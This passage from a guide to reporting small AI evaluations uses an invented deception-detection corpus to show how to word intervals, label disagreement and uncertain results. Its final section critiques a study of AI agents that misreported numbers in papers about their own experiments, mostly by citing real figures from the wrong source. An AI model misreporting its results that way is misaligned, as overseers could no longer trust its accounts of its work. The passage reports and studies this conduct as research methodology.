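To illustrate the last step, suppose the model matched the first annotator on 35 of the 50 double-labelled items, including 31 of the 41 where the two annotators agree. Dropping the nine disputed items raises its score from 70% to 76%. Disputed items are probably also harder for the model, so the increase doesn't show that the first annotator was wrong about those nine.

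Adding a range is more informative. Each item has two possible answers, so an adjudicator's decisions on the nine disputes could give the model between 31 and 40 correct answers out of 50 (62% to 80%). Neither calculation detects mistakes that both annotators made.

### Two write-ups of the same data

Here is how the researchers might report the invented corpus if they looked only for cells that beat chance:

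> Language models can recognise deception, but only under favourable conditions. The model performed significantly better than chance on long, high-stakes transcripts in finance (80%) and medicine (87%), and failed in the other six conditions. Length and domain did not interact. An expert labelled all the items.

The percentages are correct, but most of the conclusions don't follow from them. A defensible version is longer:

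> We planned to test whether the model would beat chance (50%) across an equal mix of eight conditions. In one run, it agreed with the reference labels on 84 of 120 items (70%, 95% Wilson interval 61% to 77%). Its score was 13 percentage points higher on long transcripts than on short ones (95% interval −3 to 30), 13 points higher when the stakes were high (−3 to 30) and 7 points higher in medicine than in finance (−10 to 23). The estimated interaction between length and domain was zero (−32 to 32). These four intervals use the normal approximation and are too wide to show whether the factors matter or interact. All intervals treat the items as independent. Scores in the eight cells ranged from 8 to 13 out of 15, which is no more variation than we would expect if accuracy were the same in every cell (chi-square 5.7 on 7 degrees of freedom, p = 0.57). The table of cell counts is descriptive.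 One annotator labelled all the items without seeing the model's answers. A second annotator independently labelled 50 items chosen at random and agreed on 41 (82%, kappa 0.64). The model matched the first annotator on 35 of those 50 items, and on 31 of the 41 where the annotators agreed. The results apply to this model and to finance and medicine items drawn in the same way.

The second version no longer divides the cells into two successes and six failures, because the weakest success and the strongest failure differ by one answer. It also drops the word "only", which implied that the model needs long, high-stakes transcripts. That is a claim about a difference between conditions, and the first version included no test of that difference.

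The researchers changed "language models" to "the model" because they tested only one. They now say that the model "agreed with the reference labels", not that it recognises deception, because a mistake it shared with the annotator would count as a correct answer. The interaction has an interval, which shows that the data are compatible with a large interaction in either direction. The sentence about the expert was true, but it left out whether anyone had checked the labels and what the expert could see.

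The first version also leaves out the best result, the overall score, which was the one planned test.

Many people will read only the abstract, so the sentence that reports the result there has to include the main limits: "One model agreed with a single annotator's labels on 70% of 120 pairs of transcripts (95% interval 61% to 77%), where guessing would score 50%."

### Wording for uncertain results

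The same few results cause trouble in most small evaluations. The table suggests wording for them, with figures from the invented corpus.

| Result | Misleading wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| A cell's interval includes chance | "The model performed at chance." | "The model got 11 of 15 items right (73%, Wilson interval 48% to 89%). The sample is too small to distinguish guessing from an accuracy of 85%." |
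| The test did not detect an interaction | "The effect of length is the same in both domains." | "The estimated interaction is zero, with a 95% interval from −32 to 32 points. The effect of length could differ considerably between domains." |
| Nobody has checked the labels | "We compared the answers with expert ground truth." | "One annotator labelled every item and nobody checked the labels, so the label error rate is unknown. If 12 labels were wrong, the model's true score on these items could be anywhere from 60% to 80%." |

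"Not significantly different from chance" is correct for the first result, but many readers will take it to mean the model was guessing. Reporting the interval makes that mistake less likely. The figure of 12 wrong labels in the last row is an assumption, and researchers should say why they chose it.

### Whether to print an interval for each cell

The defensible version gives a count for each cell and no interval. The choice is less clear-cut than the others.

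The main argument for leaving the intervals out is that readers will treat them as tests. If eight intervals appear beside a chance level of 50%, people will count how many exclude it and again conclude "two out of eight", without correcting for multiple comparisons. Readers are less likely to do this with counts alone. Researchers who, like Lee in the study of model routing, don't intend to draw conclusions from single cells could reasonably report only the counts.

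But bare percentages can mislead even more. If a table shows 53% in one cell and 87% in another, the difference looks large, and few readers will work out that the intervals are 30% to 75% and 62% to 96%. Some readers also need a limit for one condition, as a hospital would for medication reconciliation in the medical triage study.

For cells of about 15 items, it seems best to print the intervals and label them as descriptive in the caption. The table should then have no stars, bold type or column of verdicts. If the researchers want verdicts, they can use simultaneous intervals, which account for all eight comparisons. In the invented corpus, the exact simultaneous intervals all include 50%. With only two or three items in a cell, the interval adds little to the count, and one sentence about the uncertainty can cover the whole table.

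Calling the results "descriptive" also limits what the researchers can say in the rest of the paper. If they explain in the discussion why the model struggles with short finance transcripts, they are treating that cell as a finding. They should also choose the format before they see the results, or they may be tempted to omit the intervals only when the intervals look bad.

If the planned question was about a particular cell, that cell isn't descriptive and needs enough items to answer the question. A verified dangerous output also belongs in the main text, even if its cell has few items.

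### A published example

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. To check whether each number came from the experiment it was supposed to describe, they built a program that certifies the numbers it can trace. They tested it on new material by sampling nine numerical claims from each of eight papers. One annotator labelled all 72 claims. A second labelled 48 of them, six per paper, without seeing the first labels or the program's results.

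Much of the researchers' reporting is a good model. They fixed the program's main settings before anyone labelled a claim, and they published counts. The first annotator judged 27 of the 29 certified claims to be traceable (93%, Clopper-Pearson interval 77% to 99%). Because they had deliberately sampled extra certified claims, the researchers also reported a weighted estimate of 95%. Its interval came from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole papers because claims from the same paper are related. As a sensitivity analysis, they kept only the claims on which both annotators agreed, and the unweighted figure rose from 93% to 94%.

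The two annotators originally agreed on 41 of the 48 claims, a kappa of 0.75. A review with an AI assistant then found that four of the first annotator's labels broke the written rules. The first annotator revised them, and all four new labels matched those the second annotator had already chosen, which raised agreement to 45 claims and kappa to 0.89. The paper reports both kappas, but its abstract gives only 0.89. The revisions probably improved the labels, but 0.75 is the better measure of how consistently the two annotators applied the rules on their own.

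The first annotator also relabelled 20 claims from an earlier development sample and chose the same label for only 15. All five changes were towards "wrong source", the label for a number that belongs to a different experiment, metric or run. This suggests that the annotator had become stricter, although five is a small number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier labels may have been too generous. Their combined result, that 78 of 85 certified claims were traceable, includes 56 claims from the development sample.

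The annotators were also not fully independent. Both co-wrote the paper, and the first was present, but did not comment on any claim, while the second worked. For each claim, they saw the three pieces of evidence that the program's search had ranked highest, and they could consult other files. If the search found a plausible but wrong source, the program and both annotators could make the same mistake, which neither kappa nor the sensitivity analysis would detect.

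The cluster bootstrap interval, 85% to 100%, is probably too narrow because it comes from only eight papers. The two certified claims that weren't traceable came from at most two papers. At least 10% of resamples would leave those papers out and so contain only traceable certified claims, which is why the upper limit had to be 100%.

The paper's main finding is that most of the unsupported numbers were real numbers from the wrong source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate this share at 81%, without an interval, and the rest had no source in the agents' files. The 72 claims in the new sample included only 14 unsupported numbers, of which 12 came from the wrong source (86%, Wilson interval 60% to 96%). They restrict the finding to the benchmark they studied, and say they don't claim that agents in general misreport numbers more often than they fabricate them.
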